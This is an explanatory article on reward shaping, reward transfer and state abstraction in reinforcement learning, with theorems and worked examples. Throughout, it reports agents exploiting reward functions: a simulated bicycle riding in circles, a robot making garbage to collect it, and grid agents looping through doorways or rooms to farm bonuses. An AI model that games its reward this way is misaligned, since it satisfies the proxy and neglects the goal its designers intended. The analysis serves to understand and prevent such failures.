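# Reward shaping and transferred rewards: how a reward built for one task can favour the wrong behaviour in another

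## What are reward shaping, reward transfer and state abstraction?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Reward shaping means giving the agent extra rewards along the way so that it learns a task faster. The word "shaping" comes from psychology, where an experimenter trains an animal to do something complex by rewarding each step towards it. Reward transfer means using a reward in a task other than the one it was built or learned for. Both practices usually rely on state abstraction, a simplified description of the world that groups many detailed situations together.

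### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) uses the standard definition, which starts with a set S of states the agent can be in and a set A of actions it can take. The dynamics P(s′|s, a) give the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that step. A discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, determines how much less a reward is worth for each step the agent must wait for it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

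A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Following it produces a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, whose discounted sum is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value function V^π(s) is the agent's expected return if it starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in s and then follows π. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. An agent that knows the optimal policy's Q-function, Q\*, can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q\* in each state.

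A robot stands three moves from the exit of a building. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, and the earlier moves give no reward. With γ = 0.9, the return from walking out is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A charging point next to the robot gives an immediate reward of 5 and also ends the task. Walking has a Q-value of 8.1 and charging a Q-value of 5, so the robot should walk. If γ is lowered to 0.5, the Q-value of walking falls to 2.5 and the robot should charge. It should also charge if γ stays at 0.9 but the corridor is blocked and the way out takes eight moves, because the Q-value of walking is then about 4.8. This last change affects only the dynamics and leaves the reward function the same. The behaviour a reward favours therefore depends on the dynamics as well as on the reward, which causes most of the trouble with reusing a reward.

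### The goal, the task reward and the shaping reward

The intended goal is what the designer wants done, whether or not any reward expresses it. The task reward is the function R that everyone agrees to treat as the definition of success. The two can differ even before any shaping is added. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) repeats a textbook example of a robot that is rewarded for collecting garbage and can earn more by making new garbage to collect. The task reward in this example is based on pick-ups, although the designer wanted a clean floor.

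A shaping reward F is an extra function that the designer adds to R. In Bahrpeyma's (2026) *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges its performance by R alone. F is only a training aid, but the learning algorithm cannot distinguish it from R.

### Why designers add rewards

In many tasks, the agent gets a reward only when it succeeds, for example by winning a game, fitting a part or reaching an exit. These sparse rewards are easy to write down but hard to learn from, for reasons that Devidze explains. Until the agent happens to get a nonzero reward, it has nothing to update its policy with, so it keeps acting more or less at random. When a reward does arrive at the end of a long sequence, the agent still has to work out which of its many actions led to it.

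These two difficulties need not be equally serious. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated them in a model simple enough to solve on paper. An agent chooses a series of velocities and earns a high reward only if it ends up close to a target. "Spatial" sparsity means that few actions pay well, because the target is small. "Temporal" sparsity means that the reward depends on where the whole series of moves ends, so no single move gets a verdict of its own. In the simplest version of the model, when the agent starts far from the target, learning time grows roughly as

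e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the starting distance, measured in units of the target's effective size (which includes the agent's own exploratory wobble). Starting six units away instead of four multiplies the learning time by several thousand. Adding spatial dimensions also lengthens learning exponentially. Adding time steps hardly matters: the agent learns to reach the target first and then spends a comparatively short phase straightening its path.

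The model is linear, and it learns separate parameters for each time step, an assumption Vastola and Rajan call unrealistic. They also found that the slowdown becomes polynomial instead of exponential when the target's position varies a good deal with what the agent observes. The result is therefore not a general law about sparse rewards, but it does suggest that a good shaping reward has to widen the region in which the agent gets any useful feedback.

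Experiments on cart-pole swing-up, a standard control problem in which a motorised cart must swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there, are consistent with this. *NFQ2.0* (2025) compared learning with and without a shaping term that guides the agent towards the upright position. With the term, the agent had found good policies by about episode 70. Learning was much slower on average without it, because the agent spent many episodes wandering before it first reached the goal area by chance and began to improve. Konidaris and colleagues describe the same effect as shortening the "reward horizon", the number of correct actions an agent must take in a row before it receives a useful signal.

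As *NFQ2.0* points out, a shaping term that rewards height can favour a policy that gets the pole up to some height quickly over one that takes a little longer to reach that height but settles in the goal area sooner. The extra reward was meant as a hint about how to do the task, but it has changed which policy scores best. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) warns more generally that naive shaping can alter the optimal policy, so that the agent no longer does what the designer intended. A special form, potential-based shaping, provably avoids this under certain conditions. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, meant to express how promising the state is, and adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′.

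### Three kinds of transferred reward

In transfer learning, an agent trains on one or more source tasks and carries over some of what it learns to a target task, the one we want it to do. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists sparse rewards among the reasons to do this, since they can make learning directly on the target task very slow. The agent may, for example, use value estimates from a source task as its starting guesses in the target task. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sorts the field by the kind of knowledge transferred, and treats reward shaping as one kind among several.

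A transferred reward can play quite different roles in the new task. In the mildest case, it is a shaping reward added to a task reward that is already correct. *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes this approach. The target task keeps its own reward r, and the agent trains on r + f, where f comes from the source tasks. The method uses the Q-function learned in a source task as the potential, so f guides the agent towards moves that were promising in that task.

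A designer may also reuse a hand-written reward from one task as the entire reward for another. For example, someone may tune a scoring rule for a warehouse robot, with points for reaching the shelf and for lifting the box, then install the same rule in the next warehouse. Such rules give the agent a richer signal than a reward for success alone. But they have a history of what Devidze calls "reward bugs", which lead agents to learn poor policies even in the task the rules were written for.

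Finally, a program can learn a reward from behaviour or from judgements. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour. Preference learning fits a reward model to people's judgements of which of two outputs they prefer, and developers of large language models use rewards of this kind. Bahrpeyma counts these rewards among the imperfect proxies for the true objective, noting that a preference model reduces an entire response to one number.

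An added shaping reward leaves the task reward in place, whereas a hand-written task reward or a learned reward replaces it. Bahrpeyma uses "shaping" only for the additive case, because the standard guarantees apply directly only there. The distinction also affects how a designer can detect errors. If the shaping reward F misleads the agent, the designer can find out by comparing the agent's behaviour with the task reward R. When the transferred reward is the only R in the task, a misled agent would still score highly, so someone has to check its behaviour against the intended goal to notice the error.

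### Abstraction and aliasing

A reward can transfer between tasks only if it refers to something the tasks have in common. Konidaris and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that searches for an object in two different buildings. If the robot builds a separate map of each, the states of the first map may have no relation to the states of the second. A rule that gives a reward of 10 for reaching location 47 is meaningless in a building that has no location 47, or where that number labels an unrelated place. But if the object gives off heat in both buildings, the robot's temperature reading means the same thing in each, and the robot can learn in the first building that a rising temperature is a good sign in the second. Konidaris and colleagues propose that tasks are related when they share features with a constant meaning. They add that, for knowledge about value to transfer, the tasks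 must also give rewards in at least approximately the same way.

So a transferred reward has to be defined in terms of temperatures, rooms or distances to the nearest wall, and leave out the particulars of each building. Such a description is an abstraction, formally a function φ that maps each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an agent moving around a map. The agent's detailed state is its exact position and orientation. One can simplify this state by rounding the coordinates, attaching labels such as room names, or dropping some variables. Each choice groups the detailed states into blocks. With room labels, for example, every position in the kitchen becomes "kitchen". The abstract model may also replace small motor commands with actions such as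 "leave the room".

Cipollone and colleagues draw a small grid world in which the abstract map is enough to show that one room is not worth exploring. But an agent can't tell from the map alone whether another block of states is worth exploring, because the best route there depends on detailed transition probabilities.

One abstraction is coarser than another if it merges everything the other merges and more. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, define φ₁ as finer than φ₂ if φ₁(s₁) = φ₁(s₂) always implies φ₂(s₁) = φ₂(s₂). Describing a building by rooms is finer than describing it by floors, because two positions in the same room are always on the same floor. Coarse descriptions are attractive because they leave fewer states to learn about. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, observe that an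 exact abstraction merges only situations that are identical in every relevant respect, so it has nothing to merge in an environment where no two situations are quite alike. Useful abstractions are therefore mostly approximate, which means they ignore some real differences.

Aliasing occurs when an abstraction ignores a difference that matters, so that one abstract state covers detailed states the agent should treat differently. It can occur even when the abstraction preserves the best action in each state. Walsh and colleagues built a grid world with four variables: two coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. They asked which variables an agent could safely ignore in new tasks of the same family. An abstraction that had to preserve both the best action in each state and the value of that action kept X and Y, while one that had to preserve only the best action needed just X. Yet standard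 planning with X alone produced a policy that was suboptimal in the full task. States with the same X shared a best action but differed in how good a position the agent was in, and the planner needed that information to compare routes.

A reward that depends on the state only through φ(s) must give the same amount for any two states that φ merges. Whether this does harm depends on the task as much as on the grouping. Suppose a robot must leave a building through the loading door at the south end of a workshop, and its designer gives it a bonus for entering the workshop. In the first building, the workshop is one open space with a clear path to the door from every position, so "workshop" is a good description of the robot's state. In the second building, a row of shelving cuts the workshop in two. A robot that enters from the north gets the same bonus as one that enters from the south, even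 though the shelving blocks its way to the door. Only the dynamics have changed between the two buildings, while the bonus and the room label are the same.

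## When does an added reward change what the agent learns to do?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest, so it could keep collecting reward without ever arriving.

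Other bonuses for partial progress can have the same effect. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, describes a robot footballer that gets a small extra reward for reaching the ball. If those rewards add up to more than a goal is worth, the robot gets the most reward by "vibrating" against the ball and never trying to score.

### A loop that pays

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the bicycle problem to a row of four places, s₁ to s₄, with the goal just beyond s₄. Each move to a neighbouring place gives a reward of −1, the move into the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. Going straight from s₁ to the goal therefore gives a total reward of 100 − 3 = 97.

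If we now add a progress bonus of 3 for each move to the right within the row, an agent can gain reward by going from s₁ to s₃ and back. It loses 4 for the four moves and gains 6 for the two moves to the right, so each lap adds 2 to its total. The straight run to the goal is now worth 106, but the agent can collect an extra 100 by doing fifty laps first. Since every further lap adds another 2, the agent always does better by making one more lap before going to the goal.

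A smaller bonus would fix this case. With a bonus of b, a lap earns 2b − 4, so circling loses reward if b is below 2. But this threshold depends on the penalty per move. If a designer reuses a bonus of 1.5 in a task where the penalty is only 0.5, a lap earns 3 − 2 = +1 and the agent again gains by circling. Parr says that balancing the scales of the different rewards might solve such problems but is tricky in practice.

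### The policy invariance theorem

The progress bonus rewards moving right but does not penalize moving left. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses of this kind and proved that potential-based shaping avoids them. If the added reward is F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for the task reward R alone. This holds for any task reward and any dynamics, even if the potential Φ is a poor guide to the task.

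Suppose the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ in Klassen's row have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal has a potential of 0. With γ = 1, a move to the right still earns a bonus of 3, but a move to the left now adds a penalty of 3. The shaping rewards over a lap sum to 3 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 0, so the agent's four moves give it a total reward of −4, the same as without shaping.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which says that the optimal Q-value of an action equals the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards:

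Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′) ].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the expectation, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again within the maximum, which changes nothing because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

The middle terms are F. If we write Q̂ for Q\* − Φ, the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) ].

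This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When γ is below 1, it has only one solution, so Q̂ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. In each state, Q̂ differs from Q\* by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action, so the action with the highest value is the same in both tasks.

Klassen adds that the same shift applies to every policy's values, not only the optimal policy's. A policy that falls 2 short of the best possible value from some state still falls 2 short after shaping, so a nearly optimal solution to the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original.

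### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer can assume more about the task. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) call a reward conservative if all endless paths from the same state collect the same discounted total. They prove that a reward is conservative exactly when it comes from a bounded potential.

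So if a bonus does not come from such a potential, some state has two paths out of it that collect different totals of the bonus, say 5 and 3. In an environment where the agent must choose between these paths, and the task reward is 0 on the first and 1 on the second, the task reward alone favours the second path. Adding the bonus makes the first path better, with a total of 5 against 4.

The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so that a single action might move the agent from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. For example, they may know that a robot moves on a grid and be unsure only where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that even then, potential-based shaping is the only added reward that preserves the best policy in every environment the designer has not ruled out, provided the agent might be able to choose which of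 the possible next states it moves to. Someone who reuses a bonus from one building in another with an unknown layout is in much the same position.

Under the converse, other bonuses can still be harmless in some tasks. For example, a progress bonus of 1.5 did no harm in the row where each move had a penalty of 1. Bahrpeyma also describes wider families of shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, but each needs extra assumptions about the task, the bonus or the learning algorithm.

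### Where the episode ends

The theorem depends on the shaping rewards cancelling along the way. Over an episode of n steps their discounted sum is

F₁ + γF₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The added reward adds the potential of each intermediate state when the agent arrives and subtracts it, with the same discount, when the agent leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only the starting potential and the discounted final potential. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so it cannot favour one over another. In a task that never ends, the final term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task with finite episodes, it depends on where the agent finishes.

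Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how shaping can reverse the best choice when terminal states have nonzero potentials. Suppose an agent in a state with potential 0 can step into one of two terminal states. The first gives no task reward and has a potential of 1000. The second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping and a discount factor of γ, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent gets a higher return from the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Nearly all discount factors used in practice are higher.

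Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. Both steps then have a shaping reward of 0, so the agent's choice depends only on the task reward. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step only, but this does not work because the states just before the end could have the same difference in potential. When the final potential is zero, the shaping reward on the last step subtracts whatever potential the agent had built up.

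Grześ applies the rule to time limits too. If training stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, the state where it stops must have a potential of zero for that episode, but can keep its usual potential in others. For undiscounted tasks, Klassen's statement of the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing end state. An agent that circles forever breaks that assumption, but the added reward over a single lap can still be calculated in the same way.

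F must also use the task's discount factor. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In a discounted task, the added rewards then no longer cancel. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent moves back and forth forever between a state with potential 0, where it starts, and a state with potential 3. The simplified bonus adds up to about 1.5, while the correct one adds up to 0. The basic theorem also assumes that Φ stays fixed during training. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko that lets Φ change, provided each step uses the value of Φ(s) when the agent leaves s and the value of Φ(s′) when it arrives at s′.

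### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what potential-based shaping does to an agent while it learns. The argument concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves the entry for the chosen action by a fraction α of the error

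δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Take two such agents. One starts with some table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts at Q₀ + Φ, so each entry is higher by the potential of its state. Give both the same experience. As long as the gap between the tables is still Φ, the shaped agent's next error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

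The unshaped agent computes its error from entries that are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s), and gets

r + γ maxₐ′ (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s)).

These are equal, so both tables change by the same amount and the gap is still Φ. The same argument applies to the next step. Within one state, the gap is the same for every action, so an agent that picks the highest-valued action, perhaps with an occasional random choice, will behave identically with either table.

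A potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values of states, which the agent corrects as it learns. A bad guess does not change which policy is optimal, but it may greatly delay learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when an agent must reach a goal region and its initial Q-values are too low, the time before it first finds the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments with optimistic initial values, that time grows only polynomially. A terrible potential can therefore keep the agent from learning the optimal policy in any practical amount of time, although Parr tells students that the damage "is limited because optimal policy remains unchanged".

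The equivalence is exact when the agent stores its value estimates in a table. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their Q-values.

### How the same optimum can be easy or hard to learn

How quickly an agent learns from a shaped reward can depend on its initial Q-values, even when the potential Φ is V\*, the value of each state under the optimal policy. With this potential, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one, so the agent could in principle learn from single steps. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tried this with Q-learning on a 25 × 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. When all Q-values started at 0, the agent improved fast, though its performance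 took much longer to settle. When they all started at 1 or at −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

Both failures occur because the agent compares actions it has tried with actions it has not. If untried actions have a value of 1, the agent may have to try all of them, some several times, before it can tell which is best. If they have a value of −1, a poor action that the agent tried early can look better than every untried action, so the agent keeps choosing it.

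Müller and Kudenko show that if every Q-value starts at Q₀, trying an action for the first time raises its value only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. If the shaped rewards don't suit the starting value, a designer can add a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. This changes the reward for each step between non-terminal states by (γ − 1)c without changing which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko tested three starting values with different constants in a grid task with a reward only at the goal. The agent learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting value.

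The step that ends an episode has to subtract the constant. With γ = 0.99, a constant of −100 raises the reward for every ordinary step by 1 and the reward for the last step by 100. Müller and Kudenko tested such shifts with neural networks on two standard control problems. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step, this shift gave the best and most reliable results. In Cart Pole, where the episode ends early if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track, every shift that raised the ordinary rewards left performance close to zero. The added reward on the last step probably explains the difference, since ending an episode early means success in Mountain Car and failure in Cart Pole.

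Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for a small step in the right direction. At γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 0.9 to 0.905 gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.9, or about −0.004.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit is modest in more complex systems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison on a humanoid robot, found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, but that the potential-based terms were much more robust to changes in their scale. That fits the theorem, which holds for a potential multiplied by any number, whereas the progress bonus in Klassen's row becomes harmful above 2.

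### Navigation with a limited view

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested several of these effects together. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one, passing through the single gap in a line of wall (the SimpleCrossing task) or lava (LavaCrossing). Stepping into the lava ended the episode with a reward of 0. Reaching the goal gave a reward of up to 1, which shrank the longer the agent took, and each episode lasted at most 324 steps. The program generated a new map for each episode. The agent saw only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells and had no memory.

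They trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and changed only the reward between conditions. They registered the main comparisons in advance and ran 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, with ten runs per condition. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and another used the length of the shortest path around them. Both were −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. A third reward gave the agent a bonus whenever the straight-line potential rose but no penalty when it fell, as in the bicycle experiment.

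Limiting what the agent can see does not by itself break the guarantee because, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, the shaping rewards still cancel along every path. Unlike Grześ, they did not set the potential to zero when time ran out, so a final term remains, but after 324 steps discounting has reduced it to about 4% of the potential.

The table gives the area under each success curve, which is roughly the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over training.

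| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |

None of the 20 runs with the one-way bonus learned the task. The agents went round in loops in nearly every test episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and gives a bonus of about 0.118. Repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about 2.0 at γ = 0.99, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. The straight-line potential uses the same distances but subtracts the bonus again when the agent moves back, and most of the agents trained with it learned the task.

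On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential helped agents compared with no shaping. The evidence was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). After the early part of training, unshaped agents seldom died. They mostly ran out of time, and in 88% of those episodes they never got past the lava. The shortest path leads through the gap, so the potential supplied the information that unshaped agents lacked. The straight-line potential, which often points at the lava instead, had no measurable benefit.

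It also made the agents die more often. The potential has to be zero in lava because lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal the straight-line potential is −0.5, so a step into lava gives an immediate shaping reward of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, while a step forward gives at most 0.12. Lava is still a bad choice over the whole episode, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only the goal gives a task reward. But an agent early in training has little experience of the goal. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

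Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of cells next to lava, which made no detectable difference to learning. The lower potential discourages the agent from approaching lava, but it raises the shaping reward for stepping from those cells into the lava by the same amount. It can also penalise the only way through the lava, because the gap is in the same line as the lava cells.

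On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, shaping did not help. The straight-line potential slowed learning by a statistically significant amount. With the shortest-path potential, three of the ten runs never learned and looped until time ran out, although the average difference from no shaping was not significant. One possible cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a cell with potential −1 earns 0.01 per step. In the failed runs, the undiscounted total reward was higher for running out of time than for reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore raised the potential by 1 so that standing still was penalised, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause is unknown.

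The experiment showed no sign that shaping helps more when the agent sees less, though the uncertainty was large. It used two small grids and one set of algorithm settings, and its software rescaled the rewards during training, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. The shortest-path potential also required a full map of each new grid, which a designer who transfers a reward to an unfamiliar place may not have.

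### The task reward can still be wrong

The policy invariance theorem shows that adding a potential-based reward F to the task reward R preserves the optimal policy, but it does not show that R expresses the intended goal. For example, if a garbage-collecting robot earns more by making new garbage to pick up, a potential-based bonus for getting closer to garbage may help it learn faster, but the optimal policy is still to make a mess and clean it up.

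Whether a transferred reward can change the best policy therefore depends on how the designer uses it. If the new task already has a correct task reward, adding potential-based shaping from an old task leaves the best policy unchanged, however different the two tasks are. This also holds when the potential is computed from a simplified model of the environment. The agent may still learn slowly or, as with the lava, have accidents while learning. A transferred reward that replaces the task reward can change the best policy, and so can a reward learned from behaviour, even if part of it has the form of a potential.

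## How can a coarse abstraction make a transferred reward misleading?

A transferred reward becomes misleading when its abstraction leaves out a detail that matters in the target task but didn't matter in the source task. The abstraction may merge states with different values, or it may treat a move between two regions as possible when it is possible only from some positions. It may also omit the agent's history, which lets the agent repeatedly collect a bonus that the designer meant to give once.

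### Merging states of different worth

How much a state is worth depends on the task, so a grouping of states that suits the source task may not suit the target task. Han and Tschiatschek (2021), in *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features*, tested this in simulated rooms containing keys, stars and locked doors. They built abstractions in a standard way, by computing the optimal Q-values for a source task and merging states whose Q-values were nearly equal, and then used them to plan for a target task. The plans were worse when the two tasks had different rewards. For instance, an abstraction built for finding a key was no use for finding a star.

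For example, suppose a small open grid has the key in cell (5, 5) and the star in cell (5, 0). Cells (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both seven moves from the key, and any given move is equally good for reaching it from either cell, so the abstraction merges them. But (1, 2) is six moves from the star and (2, 1) is four. An agent that goes from (1, 2) to (2, 1) gets two moves closer to the star but ends up in the same abstract state, so a reward based on that state cannot reward this progress.

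Han and Tschiatschek propose merging two states if skills such as "find key" or "open door" have nearly the same results from both. The grouping does not use the reward, and their performance guarantee covers every task whose reward is a weighted sum of features that the environments share. In their tests, plans made with this abstraction came close to the best possible reward even when the task changed. Merging states of different worth can therefore be harmless for planning, as long as the agent's skills have similar results from those states.

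Averaging over merged experiences can also hide a good route. Burden and Kudenko (2020), in *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning*, divided the world into equal cells and tried giving each move between cells the average reward that an exploring agent had collected on the way. This worked badly in Puddle World, where an agent loses more reward the deeper it wades into a puddle. If the agent loses 20 on each of nine recorded crossings between two cells and 2 on a tenth along dry ground, the abstract model gives the crossing an average loss of 18.2, although an agent that knows the dry route would lose only 2.

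### Moves that only some positions allow

Burden and Kudenko build the abstract map from the agent's initial exploration. A program records every move the agent makes from one cell to another. Once a move is recorded, the program models it as possible from anywhere in the cell and certain to succeed. It then gives each move a reward of -1 and calculates each cell's value, which is minus the number of moves to the goal. These values serve as the potential.

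Suppose a robot has to get from a corridor to a yard through the workshop that shelving divides in two. Only the southern half has a door to the yard. Once the robot has gone through that door, the map connects the whole workshop to the yard. The corridor then has a potential of −2, the workshop −1 and the yard 0. Without discounting, the robot earns 1 for entering either half of the workshop from the corridor, even though the northern half is a dead end.

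Burden and Kudenko argue that abstract moves can be treated as certain because the agent gets the extra reward only after it has actually changed cells. This prevents rewards for impossible moves, but the agent can still be rewarded for entering a cell from which the next move is impossible. The workshop's potential is high only because the map shows the next move, into the yard, as possible. A robot in the northern half has already collected the reward for entering the workshop, even though it cannot reach the door to the yard.

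A potential-based reward subtracts the 1 when the robot leaves, whereas a simple bonus would not. Using the map in another building makes such errors more likely, because a door on the map may be blocked or missing there.

A map that counts moves between cells also ignores how long each cell takes to cross. A route through three cells that take ten steps each looks shorter than one through five cells that take two steps each, although the first takes 30 steps and the second takes 10. Burden and Kudenko acknowledge that their map can reward non-optimal behaviour for this reason, particularly when an agent moves through cells slowly. It still improved learning in all three of their test tasks. They say a coarser map is easier to solve but gives less useful guidance. Their maps had 2,500 cells in two of the tasks and 40,000 in the third.

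### Bonuses that an agent can earn again

An abstraction can also merge states that differ only in how the agent got there. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example in which action a leads from state 1 to state 2a, and action b leads from state 1 to state 2b. Action a then leads from state 2a to state 3 with no reward, but from state 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1.

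If an abstraction merges 2a and 2b into a single state 2, the result of taking action a there depends on the agent's previous action, so the merged description is no longer Markov. A designer can still build an abstract model by averaging over the merged states. With equal weights, action a leads to state 3 half the time and gives an average reward of 0.5. In the detailed task, however, action a always gives 0 if the previous action was a and always gives 1 if it was b. Vereecken and colleagues point out that the weights are a free choice, so one abstraction allows many abstract models. Weights based on how often an agent visited each state in the source task may be wrong for a target task where agents take other routes.

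For rewards, the most important missing history is often whether the agent has already earned a bonus. Devidze tested a hand-made reward in a 7 × 7 grid divided into four rooms. The agent earned 10 for reaching the goal and taking a final action there. The reward also covered five other cells, with preference given to the doorways between rooms. In each, it paid 1 for a best action and −1 for any other. The agent learned suboptimal behaviour, which Devidze attributes to "reward bugs".

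A likely cause is that the agent could collect the doorway bonus repeatedly. It can step back and forth through a doorway, collecting a reward of 1 every two steps. At the test's discount factor of 0.95, doing this forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.26, if we ignore the 10% of moves that go astray. Going straight to the goal from the last doorway takes five moves and is worth at most about 9.7, even if the agent collects another bonus on the way. The problem disappeared when Devidze kept the same five cells but chose the rewards by an optimisation that required a best policy to remain best.

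Adding one fact about the past to the state can prevent this. In another of Devidze's tests, an agent on a line had to pick up a key before going to the goal, and its state included a marker for whether it had the key. The designed reward could therefore be high for picking up the key only while the agent did not have it. Without the marker, the agent could keep collecting that reward by repeating the pick-up action without moving. A bonus of 1 each time would add up to 20 at a discount factor of 0.95, twice the reward at the goal.

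### A charger at the door and a charger further in

A robot has to find a charger. Reaching it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The designer adds a bonus of 2 for entering the room that contains the charger. The discount factor is 0.9.

In the source task, the charger stands at the door, so the step into the room also reaches the charger. That step gives a reward of 12 and ends the episode, so the robot can't collect the bonus twice, even though the reward has no rule against it. No test in the source task would therefore show a problem with the bonus.

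In the target task, the charger is five steps further in. Counting from the step on which the robot first enters the room, it gets 2 at once and 10 five steps later:

2 + 0.9⁵ × 10 = 2 + 5.90 = 7.90.

Alternatively, the robot can step out and back in forever. It then gets 2 on every second step:

2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53.

Each extra lap adds to the total, as in Klassen's row, so the best policy is now to keep walking in and out of the room and never charge.

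The reward has not changed, and "in the room" is a correct description in both tasks. But the label now covers positions at different distances from the charger, and it does not record whether the robot has been in the room before. A small change in the dynamics is enough to make the loop worth more than charging. If the charger is one step inside the door, charging is worth 2 + 9 = 11, which is more than the loop. If it is two steps inside, charging is worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1, which is less than the loop.

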